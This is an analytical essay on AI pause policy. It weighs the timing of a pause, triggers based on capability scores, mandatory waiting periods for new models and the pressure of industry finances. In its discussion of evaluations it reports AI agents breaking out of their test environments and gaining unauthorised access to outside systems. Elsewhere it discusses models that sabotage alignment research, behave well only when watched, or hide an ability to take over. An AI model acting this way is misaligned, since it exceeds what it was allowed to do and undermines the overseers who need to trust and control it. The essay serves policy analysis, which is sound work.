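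A legal limit on monthly risk can also force a pause to start later. In Gan's last case, where the yield rises and knowledge fades, a 12-month pause can keep the monthly hazard within a limit of 0.15 only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. With an earlier start, too little of the knowledge survives to protect the final models, and with a later one, the laboratory has already broken the limit. The best allowed start, month 13.5, lowers the probability of catastrophe by 43.2 percentage points, compared with 47.9 without the limit. Under the stricter limit in Gan's main scenario, 0.0492, a 12-month pause of this kind is too short whenever it starts.

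Gan also tests several policies under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. A pause near the start that moves compute into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe under all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points. A rule that makes laboratories use older models for their AI research mostly slows the later months, and its effect ranges from a 12-point increase to a 36-point decrease. Delaying late works best if safety research becomes more productive as capability or compute grows, or if danger continues after the takeoff period.

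### AI systems as safety researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides the best recent evidence that models can do safety work. Researchers had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of users and jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, aiming to improve scores on several safety tests at once without making the model much less capable in general.

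The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the researchers had held back, in longer conversations that checked the model's behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each to devise one. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

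The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans had to settle on a method in one attempt. A more important limit is that public tests already existed for all ten failures, so the agents had scores to improve. The failures that people fear most from AGI may have no such test, or may appear only in models that can tell when they are being tested.

The results support the claim that models can do safety work, and so that a pause today would achieve more than one a few years ago would have. But the case for waiting longer depends on how much more useful the next generation of models would be, which the experiment did not measure. The success on larger models is also some evidence against the claim that early findings don't carry over to later systems, although a larger model of a familiar kind is an easier test than a new kind of system.

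AI helpers may also be untrustworthy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes three ways that a plan to have each generation of AI agents help humans align the next could fail. An agent with hidden aims could sabotage the research. The agents and humans could fail to find a solution and know they had failed. Or the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither the humans nor the agents notice. This could happen even if the agents were honest, because many alignment research tasks have no clear standard of success, which makes mistakes hard to catch.

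Undetected errors are a particular problem for a pause that ends when the safety work seems finished. Developers can extend the pause if they know the research has failed, but if they don't notice, they end the pause and build a stronger model without the protection they think they have. This problem could get worse if models produce research faster than people can check it, so a late pause needs time for checking results as well as producing them.

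### Why 2026 and not 2023

Dario Amodei's change of mind reflects a version of the argument for waiting. Business Standard reports that he considers the situation in 2026 "totally different" from 2023 because current systems provide much more evidence about what they can do and how they fail. According to Gan, he also thinks that current models help safety researchers achieve much more than they could a few years earlier. On this account, the reason for waiting in 2023 no longer applies.

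The same reasoning could justify waiting again, since the models of 2027 will presumably teach researchers more than those of 2026. Amodei answers that the danger is now growing too fast. In his September essay, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He warned that, without enough safeguards, AI might be able within six to twelve months to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over large parts of the internet. He may be wrong about the timing, but if he is roughly right, his position resembles the case in which Gan finds that waiting is worthwhile. Even in that case, the best time to start a pause is well before growth is fastest.

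Incidents in July 2026 provide some evidence about containment. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had given the models fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to measure their full abilities. In the same month, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. To collect Bostrom's windfall, researchers would need to run tests of this kind on a much stronger model.

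## Whether anyone can stop at the right moment

A late pause works only if somebody recognises that the moment has come and can then halt development at once. Gan's figures depend on both, since the laboratory in the model stops in exactly the month the planner chooses. A real government would have to judge the moment from test scores and forecasts, and then get companies, and perhaps other governments, to stop.

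### Recognising the moment

The takeoff period in Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering, but developers have no agreed test for that. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. People may still do much of the work of choosing what to build and checking the result, so this may be further from full automation than it sounds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also describe their position differently, though they may be looking at much the same facts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of development to AI but says no system can yet design its own successor. OpenAI took a similar position in September 2026, while Google's Logan Kilpatrick spoke that month of "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

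METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A government that wanted to stop development when models could do a month's work alone, or about 160 working hours, would need to measure tasks ten times as long as METR reliably can.

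Scores on other tests depend on how the tester runs them. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the task to the model and returns its moves. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. If governments had agreed to pause once a model passed 90 percent, they would now have to settle which score counted.

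Forecasts are no better at identifying the right month. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as the expected date of the first general AI system. Experts surveyed that spring by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute set a demanding standard, asking about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But even forecasters who agreed on a definition could hardly time a pause to within a few months.

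Direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would be more useful, and some now exists. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* mentions a METR finding from November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. OpenAI's progress in basic training, by its main measure, also accelerated steeply in 2026, but according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. So a developer whose progress is accelerating can still be unsure whether the takeoff period has begun.

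### What a three-month error costs

Capability tests also go out of date faster as development speeds up. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory needs six months to cover the first tenth of the capability scale and about ten days to cover the last. If testers take a month to evaluate a model at month 15, the frontier advances another tenth of the scale before they report.

Suppose a government plans a 12-month pause for month 13.5, when the laboratory has covered just under two fifths of the scale, and the laboratory moves its idle research compute into safety. The table applies Gan's formulas to a pause that starts on time, three months early or three months late. The first row uses the main scenario. The second uses the case most favourable to waiting, where safety research becomes three times as productive and half of early knowledge stops applying. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe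 is 75 percent in both. These figures, like all the others in the scenario, are illustrative judgements.

| Assumptions about safety research | Three months early | On time | Three months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yield, lasting knowledge | 27% | 38% | 71% |
| Rising yield, fading knowledge | 27% | 32% | 58% |

A late start loses most of the pause's benefit in the first row and more than half of it in the second. An early start does no harm in either, because month 13.5 is already past the best date. The only reason to aim for month 13.5 in Gan's model is to meet the looser legal limit on monthly risk. In the second row, a pause can meet that limit only if it starts within a 2.3-month window that opens at month 13.5. Starting three months earlier or later than any date in that window would miss it.

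A government would also have to guess how long the takeoff period will last. If it expected 18 months, it might plan a pause for month 13.5. But if the period lasted 9 months, the shortest of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts, that pause would come 4.5 months after AI had overtaken the top human experts.

### The time between a decision and a halt

Many people who want a pause eventually, but not yet, seem to assume that someone could order it at the last minute. Supporters of an immediate pause reply that the industry would take time to stop after the decision, and that models would keep improving until it did. A government therefore has to order a pause earlier than the date it wants development to stop, to allow for that delay.

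In Gan's scenario, a government that wants development to halt at month 12 and needs six months to stop it must decide at month 6, when the hazard is about 1 percent a month. If the government needs a year, it must decide on the day the takeoff period begins. If it needs two years, it must decide a year before that, when no one has yet built the AI that defines the start of the period. The longer a government needs to stop development, the less evidence of danger it has when it must decide.

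A single company can stop its own work within weeks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by 18 August the company had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. OpenAI paused again in September. These are the easiest cases, because the company controls the machines, needs nobody's agreement and can restart whenever it likes.

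A national halt would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Only a few companies train frontier models in the United States, and some people who favour an early pause think the government could get most of the effect by ordering them to stop and working out the details later. Getting a government to give that order would be difficult. A frightening incident might prompt it, but there may be no such incident before the danger is serious, and an AI capable of taking control would have reason to hide that ability until it could succeed. The incidents of July 2026 led to pauses by companies and, in September, to a voluntary accord between the White House and leading developers, but no government ordered the industry to stop training.

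An international halt takes the longest to put in place. Supporters have to persuade officials and voters, experts have to work out how to track chips and inspect data centres, and governments have to negotiate, probably more than once. Governments may then take a year or two to prepare. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, six years pass between the agreement and the halt. The countries in that scenario can wait that long because they start early and slow AI development in the meantime. Without an early start and a slowdown, an agreement that took two years to come into force would take longer than Gan's entire takeoff period.

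Stopping the release of new models leaves the laboratory free to keep building stronger ones, though it may seem quicker. Outside researchers would also have fewer chances to examine the new models.

The argument from stopping distance counts against waiting until everyone is confident that current models are dangerous, because those models would keep improving while a halt was being arranged. It does not prove that a pause should begin now, since a government could prepare for a pause now and begin it later.

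### Keeping both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator may promise both to keep the monthly risk below a limit and not to delay development so long that a rival takes the lead. In Gan's scenario, the first promise is a ceiling of 0.0492 on the industry's monthly hazard, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The second is a deadline that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. Gan applies the deadline to every level because a rival could overtake the leader at any of them.

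If the laboratory pauses once and then resumes its old path, the deadline limits the pause to 12 months. The hazard ceiling is harder to meet, because the hazard must stay below it at three stages.

1. *Before the pause.* At full speed, the laboratory breaks the ceiling at month 13.1, after covering about a third of the scale. The pause has to start by then.
2. *During the pause.* The danger of keeping the current model in use must stay below the ceiling. In this scenario, any pause that passes the first check also passes this one, because stopping removes half the hazard at once.
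3. *After the pause.* Researchers must have learned enough to keep every later model below the ceiling, including the last one.

Because of the first check, a late pause cannot make up for an earlier breach. Safety research lowers the hazard only in the months that follow it. If the laboratory waits from month 13.1 to month 15.1, the probability of catastrophe during those two months is about 13 percent, and no later discovery can reduce it.

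One fair objection to a monthly ceiling is that people care about total risk, so a month above the limit could be worth accepting for a safer outcome. But this does not help a regulator who has promised a monthly ceiling, and a limit on total risk would require estimates of dangers much further ahead.

A 12-month pause that moves idle research compute into safety fails the third check whenever it starts, because it reduces the final hazard only to about 0.13 a month, more than twice the ceiling. Gan therefore calculates how productive safety research must be for any policy to keep both promises. Without safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. At the productivity the scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all the laboratory's compute, and the full reduction takes 17.2 months. The laboratory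 has at most 30 months, made up of the original path's 18 and the 12 the deadline allows. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can keep both promises.

A policy that Gan calls *learn-then-replay* comes close to this minimum. The laboratory spends the first year of the takeoff period entirely on safety research and then follows its old path a year late. Because compute has grown by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it, leaving the rest for safety. This works as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers get nothing from the laboratory for two and a half years and lose 13 percent of the value of its services over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months devoted entirely to it is enough,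 and the loss falls to 4.1 percent.

Learn-then-replay requires people to recognise the beginning of the takeoff period, rather than a moment late in it. They must also accept a complete halt in capability research while the model in use still looks fairly harmless.

### Agreeing on the trigger beforehand

Governments and companies could save time by deciding in advance what would make them stop. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for such conditional pauses in *We're Not Ready* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and commit to stopping if they found one before they had the protections to handle it. Karnofsky would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause, but he thought a conditional one could win wider support. People who believe dangerous AI is decades away can agree to it because they don't expect to have to stop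 for a long time.

Under a voluntary commitment, each company runs the tests and judges the results. The pause comes too late if the tests miss an ability, which becomes more likely as models learn to recognise when they are being tested. It comes too early if a model can do something in an artificial test but not in the real world. A company can also attach a condition that it never expects to be met. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June 2026, applied only if its rivals did the same, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the pledge on the grounds that one of those rivals would never slow down.

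*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to buy time but did not specify what should trigger its use. In a comment on the statement, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, stressed that the tools have to exist before anyone needs them. Shengjia Zhao, another signatory, warned that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

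This approach addresses how long it takes to stop, but not how to recognise when to stop. If inspectors could already verify what a data centre was doing, an agreement to halt might take weeks instead of years, but somebody would still have to call for it. Because the signatories set no threshold, their proposal cannot cause a pause too early, but the tools could easily arrive too late.

### Limits based on a capability score

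On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure for such a threshold in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Lower perplexity is better, and OpenAI reports its logarithm. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37 percent, and a score of 0.7 means about 50 percent.

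OpenAI's scores have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models, which have shown major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing them is a successor to the monitors that now read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

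Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it during training, before anyone has used the model, and it reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. But it covers only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that time, OpenAI taught its models to reason through problems step by step, mostly in later stages of training. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of that progress.

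The limit could also take effect at the wrong level of danger. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year when an upgrade to a model scoring about 0.76 suddenly produced a run of important results. Nobody had predicted that the turning point would come at that score. A limit of 0.75 would have come just too late to stop such a jump, and a limit of 0.8 might have stopped development for some time before anyone could say what the danger was.

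Scores from different companies are hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A common limit would need a common test that every developer kept out of its training data, and someone to decide when the monitoring was good enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

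Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity combined with other evaluations, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the models.

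Altman and Brockman do not name a body to decide whether a developer has met the standard. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes them accepting that applying it will take judgement. It is sensible to test monitoring first, but monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. Pachocki himself expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. A model that behaves well because it knows it is being observed could pass the threshold, and the halt would come too late.

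### A waiting period for every new model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, sets out five principles for American legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times reports that he proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Safety research would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

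The rule doesn't require anyone to estimate danger or make a forecast. The wait starts whenever a developer finishes training a model that advances the frontier, so it comes too early if the model is harmless, but it cannot come years too early for the industry as a whole. It also has more effect when progress is fast, which is useful when nobody knows how far along the industry is. Under Gan's equation for research speed, having to use the best model of two months earlier would slow a full-speed laboratory's research by about 9 percent at month 6 and about 45 percent at month 17.

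But the wait starts only after the developer has trained the model, so it doesn't address dangers that arise during training. The model can also do other work during the wait. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei wants separate rules for these risks, including risk assessments before each training run and before a company uses a model internally. The wait also depends on whether a company judges that a model advances the frontier and that research counts as safety work, and the company has a strong incentive to make both judgements in its own favour.

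According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could then respond to what they found in a particular model, and a long enough extension would amount to a pause on using it for research. The power to extend the wait would also give a few officials a great deal of control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the people who would regulate it.

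Anthropic's delay shows why an outside judge matters. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Anthropic set both dates and will decide when the work is good enough. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check any of this. However, Anthropic's share offering prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in it would have legal consequences.

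Olle Häggström thinks this approach is too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down when he should stop. He supposes that Anthropic builds six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would then add at most 84 days, since researchers can keep working with the previous model. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, which is a serious delay compared with an 18-month takeoff period. Slower development does make it easier to stop in time, but only if the developer is ready to stop, and a waiting period by itself always ends with development resuming.

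## Whether industry momentum makes a later pause harder

A pause depends on good timing, but it also needs people with the power and the will to stop AI development. Supporters of an early pause argue that stopping gets harder each year because more money is tied up in AI development and more people depend on it. If they are right, a government that waits for the ideal time may no longer be able to act.

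### What makes the industry hard to stop

Anthropic offers the clearest figures on momentum, because it had to publish its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

Developers commit money to chips and data centres years in advance. By the end of September, Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It must pay at least $417 billion of this whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Its agreements with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, will alone cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A six-month pause would cover nearly $19 billion of those payments. Not all of that money would be wasted,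 because Anthropic could still use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. But some suppliers rely on outside financing to build this capacity, so a long halt could also hurt lenders who had no say in the decision.

Revenue has probably grown even faster than most supporters of the 2023 letter expected. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. By the end of October 2026, it was running at $81 billion a year, nearly 2,000 times as much. At the end of September, 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. The later figures come from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

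Customers could keep using existing models during a pause on capability research, but they move quickly to newer ones. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Safak reports. After six months without a release, Anthropic would have no such models, and many of its customers would leave if rivals had some. If every developer paused, customers would have no newer models to switch to. The risk of losing revenue therefore makes a unilateral pause much harder to accept, but a joint pause only somewhat harder.

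Shareholders add another kind of pressure. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its listing had raised about $93.5 billion and that a private sale of shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies had added $26 billion. The new owners cannot simply vote to end a pause. The founders jointly hold a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticizes the arrangement for giving public shareholders no voice at all.

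The share price still matters to the people who do decide. Each founder kept a stake worth more than $18 billion, so a 10 percent fall would cost each of them more than $1.8 billion on paper. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the listing also made thousands of employees millionaires. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take as long as safety required and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", but nobody can know how firm that promise is until keeping it would cost a lot of money.

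But the same money makes a pause easier to afford. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With the new capital, it could pay the coming year's compute bills of about $70 billion three times over. A company this rich can survive a pause, though smaller rivals and heavily indebted suppliers may not.

The industry also has political weight. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, AI stocks account for nearly three quarters of this year's gains in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A halt could shrink the savings even of voters who have never paid for an AI product. Companies also use their influence both to block rules and to shape them. The Los Angeles Times says the regulation that the big AI firms have proposed amounts to self-regulation. Governments have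 their own reasons to continue AI development, above all the fear of falling behind another country.

AI now does part of the work of AI research. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. As AI speeds up research, each month of a pause gives up more progress. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a one-month pause near the end gives up as much progress as a pause of a year and a half at the beginning. AI's role in research may also make a pause harder to enforce, because a small team with a strong model could do work that once needed hundreds of experts, who would be easier to detect.

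### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with controlling any new technology. While a technology is young, society can easily change its course but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing course is slow and expensive.

AI fits this description well. In 2023 the industry was small, but in Amodei's view researchers could learn little from the models about how dangerous systems might behave. In 2026 there are real incidents to study, but one company has $895 billion of commitments. Which date is better for a pause depends on whether knowledge grows faster than the difficulty of acting on it.

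Collingridge advised favouring technologies and arrangements that people can still change after they learn more. For AI, that could mean compute contracts that let a developer defer payments during a government-ordered pause, or data centres that can switch easily from training to other work. Such measures would make a later pause cheaper without requiring anyone to decide now whether to have one.

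### Why stopping near human level could be harder

Many people who favor an eventual pause would wait until AI is about as capable as humans. Supporters of an immediate pause argue that stopping would be hardest then.

AI that could do most human work would be worth far more than today's models, so its owners would have far more to lose from a pause. Quartz reports that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". AI good enough to speed up safety research would also speed up capability research, perhaps by more, because capability gains are easier to measure than safety gains. The economy might also have changed so much by then that a plan made years earlier would no longer fit.

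A company's leaders also have a strong motive to convince themselves that the next model is probably safe. If they stop, they accept a certain loss to prevent a catastrophe that is uncertain and that a rival might cause anyway. This argument applies most clearly to a unilateral pause, but officials who fear a foreign rival face much the same choice.

Some supporters of an immediate pause accept a serious objection, that industry momentum may build opposition to AI as well as dependence on it. If AI takes people's jobs, they may come to dislike it so much that support for a halt outweighs the money opposing it.

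But this opposition might come late or aim at something other than a pause. Large job losses would probably come only after AI had become very capable, and legislatures are slow. Amodei makes a similar point about political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Workers might also demand protection from AI in their own workplaces. A law that kept AI out of offices would reduce the industry's revenue, but laboratories could keep training stronger models.

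### What happened in 2026

Developers were more willing to hold back in 2026 than in 2023, the opposite of what we would expect if momentum made restraint steadily harder. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on 12 September, and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed it within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. That suggests he thinks a listing makes restraint harder, though Yeni Safak attributes the decision to OpenAI wanting to see how investors receive Anthropic first.

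The incidents of July seem to explain much of this change. Amodei attributes his own change to the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI has begun to help build its successors. In Collingridge's terms, knowledge of the danger grew quickly enough to offset some of the growing difficulty of acting on it.

But the chief executives endorsed much less than the six-month halt that the 2023 letter had asked for. Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting training and that progress "will still seem fast". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus commits the company to admitting outside evaluators but treats the rest of pacing as something the whole industry must do together. The companies also had a selfish reason to endorse pacing. Members of Congress were calling for action before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most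 advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that volunteering for restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. So momentum seems to have reduced the limits developers will accept, though it may not have stopped them from accepting some.

The White House was the larger obstacle. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. David Sacks, a former official in his administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their appeal would otherwise look like a bid for rules that suited them. The accord that followed in late September was voluntary. Trump's objection is about rivalry with China rather than the size of the industry, so he could have raised it in 2023. It would get stronger if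 AI became more useful in war, and weaker if China agreed to slow down too.

The public has already turned against parts of the industry, even without mass unemployment. Berkowitz describes data centres as unpopular and people as panicked about doom. According to International Business Times, Anthropic warns investors that opposition to data centres has "become more organized and coordinated across jurisdictions". This is good evidence that politicians can win votes by restraining AI, but weaker evidence of support for a pause. Someone who objects to a nearby data centre may have no view on frontier training, and many people who worry about AI use it every day.

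Gan's illustrative figures suggest that even a small effect from these political changes can cancel the gain from waiting. In the case most favourable to waiting, a 12-month pause reduces the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points if it starts at the best moment, month 9.2, and by 44.8 if it starts at month 0. Suppose a government has a 30 percent chance of bringing about a pause at month 0. If momentum lowers that chance to less than about 28 percent by month 9.2, waiting is a mistake.

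Growing fear could also favor waiting. In Gan's main case, with safety research at its usual share of compute, a 12-month pause cuts the probability by 35 points if it starts at month 0 and by 23 if it starts at month 12. The later pause is the better choice if a government is more than about one and a half times as likely to achieve it as the early one, say 20 percent instead of 10. One frightening incident could easily make that much difference. But nobody can plan on such an incident, and a government that fails to get an early pause can try again, unless the first attempt makes the second harder.

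### Whether an early pause uses up political will

How long a pause can last depends on who joins it. A country that pauses alone uses up its lead, so pausing early leaves it less time to pause later. A pause that all the leading countries join can last as long as governments and voters support it, and their support can grow as well as shrink. Some supporters of a late pause confuse these two limits when they think the world will tolerate only a few months of stopping and should save them for when they matter most.

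Support for pausing might well shrink if a pause came early and nothing went wrong. From the outside, a pause that prevented a disaster looks the same as one that was never needed. Critics would point to the lost income and, if China had kept going, to having fallen behind China. People might then refuse a second pause, as Bostrom fears. Organisers could guard against this by announcing what the pause was meant to produce, such as a working method of detecting deception in current models, so that people could judge it by whether researchers delivered.

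Others expect a first pause to make the next one easier. Inspectors would learn how to check data centres, and officials would find out which orders companies could evade. The public would also see that governments can stop AI development, which many people now think impossible. Governments would then have some experience to draw on if the decisive halt came at a moment of great danger.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments learned to develop and distribute vaccines much faster, but many people came to resent the restrictions, and their opposition is now better organised than it was in 2020. An AI pause would disturb daily life far less than a lockdown, because most people would keep the AI models they already use. The strongest resentment would probably come from AI companies' investors and staff.

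Companies' own pauses offer a little evidence that a brief early pause with a clear purpose need not discredit the next one. OpenAI paused in August 2026 and again in September, so the first pause did not make it unwilling to repeat the step. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay to training, and its shares still closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day. But these pauses were short and voluntary, and the companies could end them whenever they liked. A long compulsory halt would test public patience much more.

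### Pauses that never end

Matthew Barnett worries that a pause would gain momentum of its own. Some temporary bans have become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its nuclear energy plans, and this led to a complete phase-out. Bans on human cloning have lasted for decades. The nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in 1958, and although the Soviet Union broke that moratorium in 1961, a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests. Other pauses have ended. In 2014 the United States halted funding for research that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the halt about three years later.

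An AI pause could be especially hard to lift if developers first had to prove that the next model was safe. The main fear is that a model might hide its intentions, and no test can yet rule that out. Regulators would have a reason to keep the pause, because people would blame them for a disaster but hardly for medicines that nobody discovered. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as job losses, would join the campaign to keep it. The overhang would also grow each year, and with it the feared jump in capability when the pause ended.

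Barnett's worry is partly at odds with the claim that the industry is becoming impossible to stop, because companies that still owed hundreds of billions of dollars for chips would press hard for a restart. His worry is therefore strongest for an early pause, when few people would lose money, and for a very long one, during which investors and researchers would move on. Germany did close its nuclear plants despite having an established industry, but its nuclear operators were not growing as AI developers are, and the country could buy power elsewhere.

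Opponents also argue that a pause lasting decades would need something close to a worldwide police state. Training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups, and any country that broke the ban might become enormously rich. Governments have not even managed to close tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards. If they are right, an endless pause would either be oppressive or not last. This is a strong argument against drifting into a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a pause of a year or two, which would need to control only the largest data centres.

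An automatic expiry date would help, because supporters would have to win a new vote to extend the pause. Germany's moratorium had such a date, but the date did not prevent the phase-out. Agreeing, before the pause ends, on the rules for resuming work seems to matter more.

### A pause before there was an industry

In July 1974, a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group feared, for instance, that someone might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, they met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them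 as the fears faded.

The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in the 1970s acted while they knew little about the danger, and they could stop quickly because hardly anyone had money at stake. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, started in 1976. Homeland Security News Wire credits the 1975 Asilomar conference with helping to keep research from advancing faster than the understanding of its risks, but doubts that AI companies could do the same while they are racing for profits. Commercial rivals rarely hold back, and the article cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

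The biologists also depended heavily on public grants, so governments could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. But Anthropic has just raised more than $100 billion from private investors, so a government that wanted it to stop would need a law or a court order.

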